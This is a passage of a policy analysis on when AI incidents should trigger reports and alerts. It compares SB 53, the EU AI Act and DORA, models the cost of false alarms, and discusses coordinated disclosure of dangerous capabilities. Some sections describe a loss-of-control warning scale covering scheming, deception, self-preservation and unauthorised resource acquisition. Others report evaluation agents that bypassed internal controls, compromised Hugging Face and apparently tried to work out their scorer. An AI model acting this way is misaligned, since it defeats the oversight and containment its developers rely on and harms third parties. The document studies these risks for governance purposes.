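A walkthrough of ten cases by the framework's own designers is weak evidence of its accuracy. Nobody independent decided beforehand what the right outcomes were, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that different assessors might judge the same facts differently. Even if all ten outcomes were right and the cases were a random sample, the true error rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. But the designers chose the cases to cover particular kinds of danger and included no ordinary, harmless faults, so the test can't be used to estimate how many false alarms the framework would raise in daily use. It is better at exposing gaps in the rules, which Gomez and colleagues trace to four patterns.

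### Waiting for harm that the developer cannot see

When someone steals a model's weights, the developer may discover the theft the same day, but it may never learn about an attack that the thief carries out months later on a different computer. If only harm triggers an alert, the developer has to report something it can't observe, and the victims of the attack have no way to know about the theft.

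Gomez and colleagues argue for reporting before harm occurs if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the harm. They criticise SB 53 on these grounds, but their misreading of the law understates their case. They quote it as covering theft of model weights that leads to death, bodily injury or property damage. The reference to property comes from the law's whistleblower chapter, which defines critical safety incidents separately. The definition that governs reports to the Office of Emergency Services covers only death and bodily injury. If a thief used stolen weights to do $10 million in property damage without hurting anyone, the theft would not be reportable on that ground.

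Gomez and colleagues are right that SB 53's deception clause doesn't require confirmed harm, but they leave out its conditions. The developer has to conclude that the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Two developers could therefore disagree about whether to report the same behaviour. They also call the clause the only current trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm, but the EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches looks like another.

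### Many small incidents with one cause

At its peak rate, Grok would have produced about 160,000 of the images in a day. A rule applied to each image separately can miss the scale of the harm. SB 53 refers to catastrophic harm from "a single incident" and has no provision for counting related incidents together.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets the EU's rules for operational failures in finance, requires financial companies to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. Suppose a faulty update at a bank causes three outages, each affecting 40,000 different clients. None reaches DORA's threshold of 100,000 clients, but together they affect 120,000.

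A sequential test measures how often new problems arise, so it should count several actions caused by one faulty setting as one problem. To measure how much harm the setting has caused, a developer should add up all its effects.

Grouping is harder when several systems or companies contribute. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 assume one system and one occurrence. They point to fuel-pricing algorithms in Germany that reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit agreement. In the espionage case, the attackers split the work into tasks that each looked innocent, and Fernández Ashman and colleagues doubt the draft would make the combined attack clearly reportable. They also criticise the draft for giving users, researchers and whistleblowers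 no structured way to report.

Outside reports matter because developers may lack the data to see a cluster of incidents. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian campaign, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even complete data-sharing between AI developers would not have revealed it. Before seeing the cases, a coordinator should also fix the permitted causes and the time window for grouping incidents. Otherwise, "the same root cause" could mean something as broad as the use of chatbots by vulnerable people, and almost any set of incidents would eventually cross a threshold.

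### Thresholds that nobody can check in time

The EU AI Act counts a breach of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as a serious incident. To monitor for such breaches, a developer would have to list the obligations, decide what would breach each one, and identify signs of a breach in its own data. "Serious harm" to health can also be hard to detect, because a developer may have no medical information about its users.

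SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are easier to understand but very high. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, yet falls below both thresholds. The law covers more incidents than their account suggests, because one death or bodily injury is enough if it results from weight theft or loss of control. But their example would probably fall outside the law unless psychological harm counted as bodily injury.

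DORA's thresholds are lower and use quantities that a company can usually find in its own records:

- more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- effects in at least two EU countries
- a financial impact above €100,000.

The financial threshold is roughly a ten-thousandth of SB 53's. Copying these figures for AI would be a mistake because they measure the disruption of a financial service. An agent that quietly copies one hospital's login details might affect few people at first and interrupt no services. AI rules could use the same method of setting moderate thresholds on several measurable quantities, and add quantities suited to agents, such as the number of outside systems an agent has entered.

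### Harm without a beginning or an end

Psychological harm from chatbots may continue for years across a large population without any identifiable event, which Gomez and colleagues call a standing condition. If the existence of harm triggers an alert, the alert never ends and recipients learn nothing new from it, but if only distinct events can trigger alerts, this kind of harm never triggers one.

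They propose setting a tolerance, as banks do for fraud losses, and alerting when the rate, severity or distribution of harm changes abnormally. OpenAI's figure of 500,000 users is about 0.07% of its weekly users. In a random sample of a million users, about 700 would show the risk factors, and that number would typically vary by about 26 in either direction by chance. A rise to 800 would therefore be a clear signal, although the rate would still be only 0.08%.

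But this sort of alert detects only changes, so it would miss harm that stays at a steady but unacceptable level. Gomez and colleagues also suggest thresholds for particular kinds of harm, and an absolute threshold would help here. A count of users with risk factors also does not show how many the chatbot harmed, because some would have had the same difficulties without it.

The method also requires shared definitions and continuous data. OpenAI counts risk factors for psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", found a severe form in fewer than one in 1,000, and reported that it had become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Nobody can combine these figures. A developer that chooses its own baseline can also choose one that makes its current level of harm look normal.

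### A warning scale for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale for patterns of AI behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The institute, a US think tank, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to track threats. An indicator is a behaviour that could signal loss of control, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The seven indicators are:

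- scheming, or covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned
- manipulation of people, including coordination with other AI systems that circumvents human control
- deception, by false statements or by leaving out important facts
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or concealing errors
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as access permissions or data
- goal misgeneralisation, where a system competently pursues an unintended goal that worked in training but causes harm in a new situation
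- drift, a gradual loss of alignment while a system is in use.

The warning level depends on where these behaviours appear and how serious they are.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or production |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
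| 3 | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Fundamental compromise of control, ineffective corrective measures and harm at scale |

The institute says all seven indicators have already appeared across experiments, research and production systems. The bottom of the scale can therefore no longer provide new warnings, and a useful alert would have to come from a move between the higher levels.

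The attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard the scale is to apply. According to CNA, OpenAI said that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a cyber evaluation had joined the attack. Level 4 seems the best fit, because only Levels 4 and 5 include measurable harm, and Level 5 requires harm on a larger scale than one compromised company.

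Someone else could reasonably choose Level 1, because the agents were taking part in an evaluation and no customer was using them, but that gives little weight to the fact that they had left the test environment and reached a real company. Level 4 is also ambiguous. If meeting any one of its four conditions is enough, the attack qualifies because it harmed Hugging Face. If all four must hold, Level 2 fits better, because a single attack isn't widespread.

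The number of indicators present is also open to dispute. The agents acquired resources without authorisation, and their coordination could count as manipulation under the institute's broad definition. METR judged that they were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation's scorer worked. An assessor could count this as goal misgeneralisation, a third indicator, depending on how they interpret the agents' training. A coordinator using the scale would need to state whether meeting one of the Level 4 conditions is enough, and whether a test agent that reaches an outside system counts as a production incident. The scale also combines the rating of an incident with that of the whole field, and the coordinator would do better to rate them separately.

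### Should a trigger require harm?

The case for requiring harm is that it makes the duty to report clear and keeps reports few enough for officials to read. A court can examine an injury or a financial loss, so a developer knows when it has broken the law by staying silent. A trigger based on events alone would generate many more reports, because it would cover cases like the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, in which the investigators found no resulting harm. If every such event required a formal report, the developers that tested their models most thoroughly would have the most to report, which could discourage them from looking for problems. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by excluding deception in tests designed to provoke it.

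The argument for event triggers is that a warning must arrive while someone can still act on it. Harm triggers also discourage developers from investigating an event's consequences, because finding an injury creates a duty to report. Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should be mandatory because developers have the clearest view of most dangers before harm occurs and the least incentive to disclose them.

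The cost-loss rule favours event triggers for warnings that take little effort. Waiting for confirmed harm sets the probability threshold at 100%, whereas the coordinator's original quiet notice was worth sending even at a probability below 1%. A law could require such a notice when an agent enters an outside system, and reserve the full incident report and its penalties for confirmed harm. The law would still need to define the event precisely, since a word like "significant" would bring back the disagreements that an event trigger should avoid.

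The same reasoning supports a much higher threshold for stopping a model altogether. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic has proposed a federal bill with such a threshold. The government could block a model's release or continued operation only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, or of causing $1 billion in financial damage. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developers' control. The headline is misleading because serious injuries count too and the government could act before anyone died.

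Independent evaluators under the Commerce Department would judge whether these conditions held. Only that department could then ask for a halt, and only federal judges in the District of Columbia could order one. Truthout sees a conflict of interest because AI companies might pay the evaluators' salaries. Anthropic calls the proposals "sensible policies".

A halt deprives every user of the model, so it needs stronger grounds than a notice does. But the bill gives figures for how large the harm must be, and indicates how probable it must be only with the word "imminent". Those figures would also be a poor trigger for reports, which need a much lower threshold. To show a judge that a disaster on this scale is imminent, the Commerce Department would need evidence from smaller events, and it can't count on getting that evidence unless developers have to report them.

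## What false alarms cost

In the coordinator's case, about 86 of every 100 quiet notices would be false alarms, even when sent after the monitor's flag. The cost-loss rule allows this rate because the only harm from a false alarm that it includes is the wasted response. False alarms can also make recipients less willing to act on the next warning, take up time they need for other reports, and harm a developer that has done nothing wrong.

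Wasted effort is the easiest of these harms to measure, though it often falls on people who never received the alert. When Anthropic returned its model Claude Fable 5 to service in mid-2026 after a suspension, it added a new classifier to screen requests for misuse, and acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Nobody has shown that the concern behind the change was a false alarm, but programmers lose the same amount of time either way.

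### The shepherd's threshold

Lost trust changes the best threshold for warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, show this with Aesop's fable, in which villagers ignore a shepherd boy when a wolf finally comes. They price the villagers' response at $60 (six people for an hour at $10 each) and the loss from an attack at $600 (three sheep at $200 each). The cost-loss ratio is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he puts the probability above 10%. If most of his warnings came at probabilities close to 10%, up to 90% of them would be false, but the villagers should still answer every one. In the fable, they stopped responding when about 67% had been false.

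Roulston and Smith add a compliance rate *q*, the probability that recipients act on a warning. A warning about a danger of probability *p* then has an average cost of

*qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL*.

If *q* is the same at every threshold, the best threshold is still *C*/*L*, because a warning that half the recipients ignore does half as much good and costs half as much. If more false alarms reduce compliance, the best threshold is higher. Each warning about an unlikely danger then makes people less likely to respond when the danger is almost certain, so the forecaster should issue fewer doubtful warnings to keep people responding to the others.

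In the simplest version of the model, forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Compliance equals the threshold, so people respond to 30% of the warnings from a forecaster who warns at 30% and above. With the village's costs, the best threshold is 59%, compared with 10% if the villagers answered every warning. Raising the threshold from 10% to 59% cuts the average cost per forecast from $276 to $199. With a 10% threshold and full compliance, the cost would be $57, so raising the threshold recovers only about a third of the cost of lost trust.

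In this version, the best threshold is 58% even when precautions cost almost nothing. Roulston and Smith point out that this is close to the 60% threshold the UK Met Office then used for early warnings of severe weather. The Met Office's threshold looks too high under the ordinary cost-loss rule, but imperfect compliance might justify it.

In the full model, compliance equals the threshold raised to the power *λ*, which measures how intolerant recipients are of false alarms. At *λ* = 0, everyone always responds. If precautions cost almost nothing and forecasts are evenly spread, the best threshold is √(*λ*/(*λ* + 2)), which is 30% when *λ* is 0.2 and 77% when it is 3. The best threshold is therefore furthest above the cost-loss ratio when precautions are cheap and recipients are very intolerant of false alarms.

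Raising the warning threshold, however, helps most when recipients are only moderately intolerant of false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 and *λ* at about 0.2, moving the threshold from 1% to 30% cuts the average cost by more than half. The largest saving is about 30% at a ratio of 0.1 and very small at 0.5. If confident forecasts are rare and recipients are very intolerant, the saving is below 5%, because people respond only to near-certain warnings, which are rare.

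Warnings about grave AI dangers probably resemble this last case, since the evidence is seldom strong enough to make anyone confident before harm occurs. A coordinator that raised its threshold for issuing alerts to win back attention would lose early notices and gain little. But this conclusion depends on the shape of the compliance curve, which Roulston and Smith assumed and described as poorly understood.

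### Whether people stop heeding warnings

An evacuation siren in the town of Carnation has repeatedly sounded by mistake. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody was following him, according to Nautilus. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she thought this was probably the wrong decision.

Studies of larger populations disagree about how common this is. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Simmons and Sutter, compared tornado casualties across areas of the United States with different false alarm rates, using data starting in 1986. It found strong statistical evidence of a cry-wolf effect, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that a tornado is more likely to kill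 people in areas with an above-average rate of false alarms. After US forecasters later raised their threshold for warnings, false alarms became rarer, but forecasters also missed more tornadoes and gave residents less time to take cover.

On average, 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). The paper used four surveys with 4,162 responses from the south-eastern United States and found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to respond to warnings. Neither the actual share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether residents said they took protective action. Residents' estimates of the false alarm share did not match the real figures, and those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they took shelter.

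Both kinds of study have weaknesses. Casualty figures count actual deaths and injuries, but areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. Surveys give more direct evidence of how people decide whether to act on a warning, but they rely on people's accounts of their own behaviour.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) varied false alarms directly in an experiment. Over a series of trials, participants used a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a decision aid to decide whether to salt a town's roads. False alarms had a significant but moderate effect among the 354 participants, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015).

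False alarms therefore probably reduce compliance, but less than the fable suggests. The effect could be stronger for AI alerts. A hospital's security team that receives 20 notices from the same coordinator will know how many were false alarms, whereas the residents in the surveys had little idea how often their county's warnings had been false.

### Too many reports to read

Recipients who trust every warning may still lack the time to investigate them all. In the made-up year with 1,000 signals, lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 raised the number of alerts from 25 to 136 and the number of real dangers among them from 10 to 16. Suppose the coordinator's staff can investigate only 50 alerts a year. At a threshold of 80, they investigate all 25 alerts and find the 10 real dangers among them. At 60, they investigate 50 of the 136 and, if they choose at random, find about 6. The lower threshold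 then misses more dangers than the higher one, which can't happen when staff have time for every alert. They would need to investigate at least 85 alerts a year to find 10 dangers at the lower threshold.

Alert overload does the most damage when recipients can't tell which alerts are urgent. The problem disappears if every alert carries an urgency score, because staff can start with the highest.

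*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early warning system for advanced AI, warns that if the law does not clearly define which capabilities developers have to report, they may report too much to avoid liability and overwhelm the coordinator and the defenders. The proposal cites the CyberTipline, through which US companies have to report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

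The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 of them as urgent, or about 1 in 400. More than 10% of the reports from companies lacked enough information to determine where the offence had occurred.

In 2024, Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* traced the system's problems to low-quality reports from many platforms, slow technical improvement at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), and legal limits on what NCMEC and the police may do. The researchers interviewed 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police agencies and civil society groups. They write in Lawfare that officers believe they spend time on reports they should have set aside and overlook some that look minor but could reveal ongoing abuse. Stanford Law School's *Stanford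 Internet Observatory's CyberTipline Report* includes an example of two reports that gave no indication of which deserved priority. According to a passage from the study quoted in Techdirt, nobody knows what share of reports would lead to an abuser if police investigated them fully. Without that figure, it is hard to work out how many reports the system should encourage.

AI development has already added to the load of false reports. In 2025 Amazon filed 1,098,047 reports of suspected abuse material that its automated scans had flagged in public web data before it trained its models on that data. Human reviewers found that 99.6% of the reports were false positives. Amazon withdrew 1,093,671 of them, leaving 4,376. Spending one minute on each withdrawn report would have taken one person about nine years of full-time work.

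According to NCMEC's report, Amazon's submissions also contained no actionable information about offenders or victims. Amazon responded, in a statement in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, that it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024. The warning does not excuse filing the reports before anyone had checked them. An AI developer that forwarded every flag from an automated monitor would create the same problem for a coordinator.

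### A developer wrongly named

Even the sender of a report can suffer if others misread it. NCMEC included Amazon's submissions in its count of reports connected with generative AI, which rose 22-fold, from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025. Without Amazon's 1.1 million, the increase would have been about sixfold. A researcher writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes how news coverage of the figures for early 2025 left their meaning unclear. Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, but a reader who saw only the count could easily have concluded that Amazon's models were producing such material.

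If an alert names a developer and the danger turns out not to exist, the developer may already have lost customers, and some people who read the accusation will never see the correction. A rival might even raise an alarm to cause such losses. Fear of losing customers also discourages companies from reporting.

Aviation offers a partial answer. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents involving AI agents, points to EU rules that make reporting mandatory, protect reporters from punishment, and require identifying details to be removed. It suggests a similar approach for AI and recommends giving different recipients different amounts of detail. Public reports would use categories broad enough for each to contain many cases.

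Leaving the affected system's name out of an alert protects its developer but makes it harder for defenders to respond. A hospital can't check whether it uses the system unless it knows which system it is. The coordinator can give the name to organisations that have to act and leave it out of wider notices. But so few companies build the most advanced models that a description of the incident may identify the developer anyway.

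### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A false alarm about an asteroid in 2025 did little lasting damage. According to Borzych's review for NASA, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025), a telescope in Chile discovered the object on 27 December 2024. Its estimated size was 40 to 90 metres, enough to devastate a city. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and modellers set up on a UN recommendation, must issue a warning when an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth.

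The estimate passed 1% in late January, and IAWN's *Potential Asteroid Impact Notification* (2025), dated 29 January, gave a 1.3% probability of impact on 22 December 2032. It was the first such notice outside an exercise, and the UN passed it to member states the next day. The probability reached 3.1% on 18 February and had fallen below 1% by 21 February. Three days later, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) went to the same recipients, giving a probability of 0.004% and reporting no significant risk for the next century.

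The rise did not mean that the first estimate was wrong. Early observations left a wide band of positions that the asteroid might occupy on the day in question, and Earth filled a small part of it. As new observations narrowed the band, Earth filled a growing share for as long as it remained inside. If Earth takes up 1 unit of a band 100 units wide, the probability of impact is about 1%, and if the band shrinks to 32 units, the probability rises to about 3%. Further observations then placed Earth outside the band, and the probability fell sharply. Even at the forecast's peak, the asteroid had about a 97% chance of missing Earth.

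The alert was defensible because of how IAWN and the space agencies prepared for it and responded to it. The threshold came from criteria reported to a UN committee in 2017, so nobody could have chosen it to exaggerate or play down this asteroid. Three centres separately calculated the probability of impact and got 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3% at the peak. The notice was also meant to prompt an inexpensive response. As WBHM's *Astronomers are tracking an asteroid that could hit Earth in 2032* explains, it alerted astronomers to collect as much information as possible. They used at least 63 observatories and other facilities, and their observations settled whether the asteroid would hit Earth.

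Space agencies held off on the expensive response, a mission to deflect the asteroid. The asteroid met the criteria for planning one, but the criteria are not binding, and on 5 February the international planning group judged it premature to recommend a mission. The group decided to reconsider by early May, when the asteroid would fade from view, because the wait would lose little time.

NASA and ESA, the European Space Agency, still had to answer many press inquiries, and one newspaper redrew a map of the possible impact zone to include countries outside the original. Borzych also found that some specialists heard too late. Operators of the Goldstone radar told him that they would probably have detected the asteroid if they had received a message by 28 December, which might have kept the alarm from growing. He considers this unlikely in practice, because nobody yet knew that the object mattered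 and the operators were away for the holidays. He still recommends alerting such specialists at a lower level of risk, which asteroids reach two or three times a year.

Astronomers had advantages that a coordinator of AI alerts lacks. They could calculate the probability from well-understood physics, they knew when better data would arrive, and they had almost eight years to prepare.

### What the remedies cost

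Graded alert levels reduce the effort wasted on a false alarm, but they slow the response because officials have to make a new decision at each level. The delay mattered little for a possible asteroid impact in 2032, which was years away, but an AI agent moving through a hospital's network could do its damage while officials discussed whether to escalate. Recipients may also learn to ignore the lowest level and then miss real incidents.

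Stating the probability lets recipients weigh it against their own costs. Roulston and Smith favour this because a forecaster who gives only a warning has already made assumptions about the recipients' costs and patience. Research described in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) found that people are more likely to trust and follow weather warnings that include a probability. But someone told that the probability is 15% may do nothing, even if precautions are worth taking at 2%. Laboratory experiments suggest that combining the figure with a recommendation keeps most of the benefits of both. Working out the figure also takes time, and for AI it may be little more than a guess, so a coordinator should give a range and send the notice without waiting for a better estimate.

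Publishing the reasons for an alert lets outsiders check whether it followed its stated rule. It is less useful for persuading recipients, since experiments have found little benefit from explaining how a recommendation follows from the risk. Writing and approving an explanation also delays the alert. NASA and ESA held up information by a few days at most while they agreed on their public messages, but a few days would be too long for an alert about stolen passwords, which a thief could use the same day. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes a short initial report that marks each entry as known, estimated or unknown, with detailed causes in later reports, which avoids most of the delay. If the reasons would reveal a weakness that attackers could exploit, the coordinator should leave out those details but still send the alert.

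An expiry date tells recipients how long to keep up their precautions. Without one, they have to guess. Black and Ashley (2011) describe evidence that tornado warnings up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced casualties, while longer notice was associated with more deaths than no warning at all. One possible reason is that people decide a warning was false when no tornado soon follows. But a fixed expiry date causes misses if the danger outlasts it. If one real danger in ten takes more than two weeks to appear, a two-week alert will leave recipients unprepared for that one. The coordinator should therefore review the alert on its expiry date and either renew it or cancel it explicitly.

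The threshold for cancelling an alert should be lower than the threshold for raising it. Suppose the coordinator's estimates on five successive days are 11%, 9%, 12%, 8% and 11%. With a single threshold of 10%, the coordinator would raise the alert three times and cancel it twice. If it still raised the alert at 10% but cancelled only below 4%, it would raise the alert once and not cancel it during those five days.

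The size of the gap depends on what it costs to start again. Let *K* be the cost of keeping the precautions for another day and *L* the loss they would avert that day if the danger is real. Let *R* be the cost of restoring the precautions after a cancellation, and *s* the chance of having to do so. As a rough rule, the coordinator should cancel when

*p* < (*K* − *sR*)/*L*.

If *K* is 10 and *L* is 100, the threshold for cancelling would be 10% if restarting were free. If restarting costs 20 and there is a 30% chance of having to restart, the threshold drops to 4%. The lower threshold reduces misses but delays the end of the alert. If the danger has passed but the estimated risk stays at 6%, a hospital may keep its systems offline for no benefit.

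IAWN uses 1% both to issue a notice and to announce that the danger has receded. In practice it left a wide gap between the two, because it kept watching the asteroid after the probability fell below 1%. NASA's simulations had also shown that the probability was unlikely to rise again, so *s* was small. But the cancellation applied only to Earth. The asteroid's chance of hitting the Moon stood at 4.3% in June 2025, and astronomers did not rule out that impact until March 2026, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*. A cancellation should therefore state exactly which danger has passed.

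## Who is told, in what order, and what they do

The notice about asteroid 2024 YR4 followed an established route, from the warning network to the UN and then to its member states. AI alerts have no such route, but *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 paper that draws on interviews with 66 experts, proposes one in detail. A dual-use capability is one that poses a serious risk to security or public safety but may also help people defend against such risks. One example is the ability to find software flaws, which attackers can exploit and defenders can repair.

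The proposal covers capability alarms. An alert about an incident has to follow the same route and also reach anyone whose systems the agent has already entered.

### Finders, coordinator and defenders

Finders are the people who first notice a dangerous capability. They may work for the developer, for a testing company it has hired or for a government, or they may be independent researchers. They report to the coordinator, which sorts the reports and passes the important ones to defenders. What defenders can do depends on who they are:

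- Government agencies can test similar models for the same capability, strengthen threatened infrastructure and warn allied governments.
- The developer can restrict access to the model, pause its release and protect its weights from theft.
- Cloud computing companies can refuse to run a model or shut down a system that is misbehaving.
- Companies that make DNA to order can improve the checks that stop customers from buying dangerous sequences.

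Defenders hear before the public because these steps take time. According to the proposal, the steps can succeed only if malicious actors either don't know about the capability or have no access to a model that has it. Publicity reveals the capability to them, and theft of the weights or a rival's progress can give them access.

Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. Suppose every organisation that receives a report has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with 10 recipients and 63% with 100. A coordinator therefore has reason to start with the few defenders whose help it needs first, and to tell others when they have something to do.

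### What a report contains and how the coordinator sorts it

Under the proposal, a report identifies the developer and the model and states how sensitive the information is. It lists every test of dangerous capabilities, with the results and the effort that went into testing. It also describes the developer's precautions, its plan for responding to an incident, and the amount, type and location of the computing power used in training. The coordinator can withhold details that defenders don't need, such as the names of testers.

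Reports leave out the model's architecture, its training data, and the techniques for training and fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose). These are trade secrets, and a thief could use them to build a competing model. But leaving out the fine-tuning techniques could make some reports hard to check. In one of the proposal's scenarios, researchers discover a dangerous capability partly through fine-tuning. An agency that didn't know how they fine-tuned the model might test the same model and miss the capability. The coordinator could solve this by giving such details only to the team that repeats the test.

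The coordinator sends each report to a working group led by an agency that knows the field. CISA would lead on cyberattacks, for example, and the National Nuclear Security Administration might lead on nuclear weapons. Everyone in the group receives the report at once, so agencies don't have to work out whom else to consult. Deception and autonomous action by AI systems fall outside any agency's established duties, so the coordinator would handle those reports itself until it found a suitable agency. Control incidents also fall outside any agency's established duties.

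The proposal recommends deciding which reports are urgent by adapting a system that CISA uses for software flaws. In that system, the response to a flaw ranges from "track" to "act", depending on the flaw's technical impact, how easily attackers could automate its use and what it could do to public well-being. The proposal recommends this over the better-known scores from 1 to 10, which can be subjective and don't always show how widespread a flaw is. A category linked to a response is also easier to combine with the cost-loss rule, which sets a separate threshold for each response. But the categories still need rough numbers, because one official might take "high" to mean 10 expected deaths and another 1,000. If a threat could kill hundreds or thousands of people, the case would go to the president and the National Security Council.

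The proposed office would have 15 staff and an annual budget of $8 million to handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year, or up to about 67 per staff member. Most would come from the 5 to 10 companies with the most advanced models, which are expected to run tests roughly every quarter. If ten companies each tested five capabilities every quarter, they would produce 200 sets of results a year.

Incidents would add to this. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar estimates that probably more than 80 cases of unauthorised action by agents came to light between July and October 2026. Some of the actions happened earlier, but if that pace continued, about 240 cases would come to light each year. Reconstructing what an agent did may also take staff much longer than reading a test result, so an office handling both kinds of report would probably need more people.

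### The cyber scenario, step by step

The proposal illustrates the process with an invented case:

1. Partway through training a model, a leading developer finds that it has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure without human help.
2. The developer reports this to the coordinator.
3. The coordinator passes the report to CISA, as head of the working group on cyber threats.
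4. CISA runs its own tests, finds the results alarming and informs the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer strengthens security around the model and restricts its use.
5. The agencies responsible for different kinds of infrastructure work with the developer to find flaws using the model itself, so that operators can repair them. Policymakers also require developers to protect their models better against theft.
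6. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks US infrastructure with it, but the attack has little effect because the major flaws are gone.

The scenario shows how the parts fit together, but it can't show that the system would work, because every step succeeds. It assumes that CISA has the skills to check the result, the operators make the repairs, nobody leaks the information, and the hostile country needs a full year to catch up.

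Small delays could change the outcome. Suppose that the hostile country will have its model in twelve months, reporting and checking take two months, and repairs take nine. The defenders finish one month early. If the developer first spends three months making sure of its result, they finish two months late. A developer should therefore report a credible result as provisional while still checking it.

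In 2026, some developers gave defenders a head start without a coordinator, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Google with Gemini 4 Argon. But each developer chose for itself which defenders to include.

### Why a capability can't be patched like a bug

The proposal borrows from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual way of handling software flaws. Both give people who can reduce the danger a private head start. In software, someone who discovers a flaw tells the company that makes the program, directly or through a coordinator. The company writes a patch, users install it, and the details become public once most users have had a chance to protect themselves.

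A software company can usually repair a flaw without making its program less useful, but a model's ability to find flaws is harder to remove because defenders need it to find those flaws before attackers do. The developer can restrict its own model but not another developer's model with the same ability. Other people, such as the operators of power grids and water systems, then have to do most of the repair work.

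In the proposal's second scenario, a model helps design viruses, and its designs could get past the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. The model's developer can limit who uses it, but a much wider range of people could build a similar model within 6 to 12 months. Patching the model is therefore not enough, and suppliers, researchers and government agencies have to develop a better way to screen orders.

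A patch also provides a natural date for publication, but defensive work against a capability may have no clear end. The coordinator would then have to choose a date by judging how much defenders can still do in private and how soon others will have the capability anyway.

Capabilities also tend to grow gradually. Several experts interviewed for the proposal feared that a system built to respond to sudden jumps would miss a danger that grew in small steps. A shorter memo, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), recommends starting with a "fire alarm" for large jumps and moving to continuous monitoring if the evidence of danger grows. Given how fast cyber capabilities have advanced since then, there is a good case for moving to continuous monitoring now, at least for cyberattacks.

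The comparison with software works better for some control incidents. If an agent gets out of a test environment through a misconfigured network, the operator can fix the network and warn others that use the same configuration. But the agent may still find another way out.

### Sharing among developers and notice before release

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI developers, already gives its members a private channel for sharing information. According to the slides from NIST's May 2026 workshop, the channel covers weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A developer can use it to warn the companies most likely to have the same problem.

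The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, and a warning to its members doesn't automatically reach a hospital, a government or a developer outside the Forum. In 2024, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found it unclear how far members would share test results, because they feared leaks of trade secrets and were unsure what competition law allowed.

The workshop slides also warn against designing private channels so that using them accidentally triggers a duty to report. If every early warning to another developer started a legal deadline, companies might delay warnings until their lawyers had approved them. But only the exchange of information should be exempt. If the law already requires a developer to report an incident, telling the Forum about it should not remove that duty.

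Developers can also notify the US government before they release a model. In 2023, several leading companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to share safety information. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest making such promises more precise through written agreements that would specify how agencies may use the information, keep it confidential and prevent its use in competition cases. An agreement could also specify whom a developer should contact and what to send, but a company that didn't want to share information could decline to sign.

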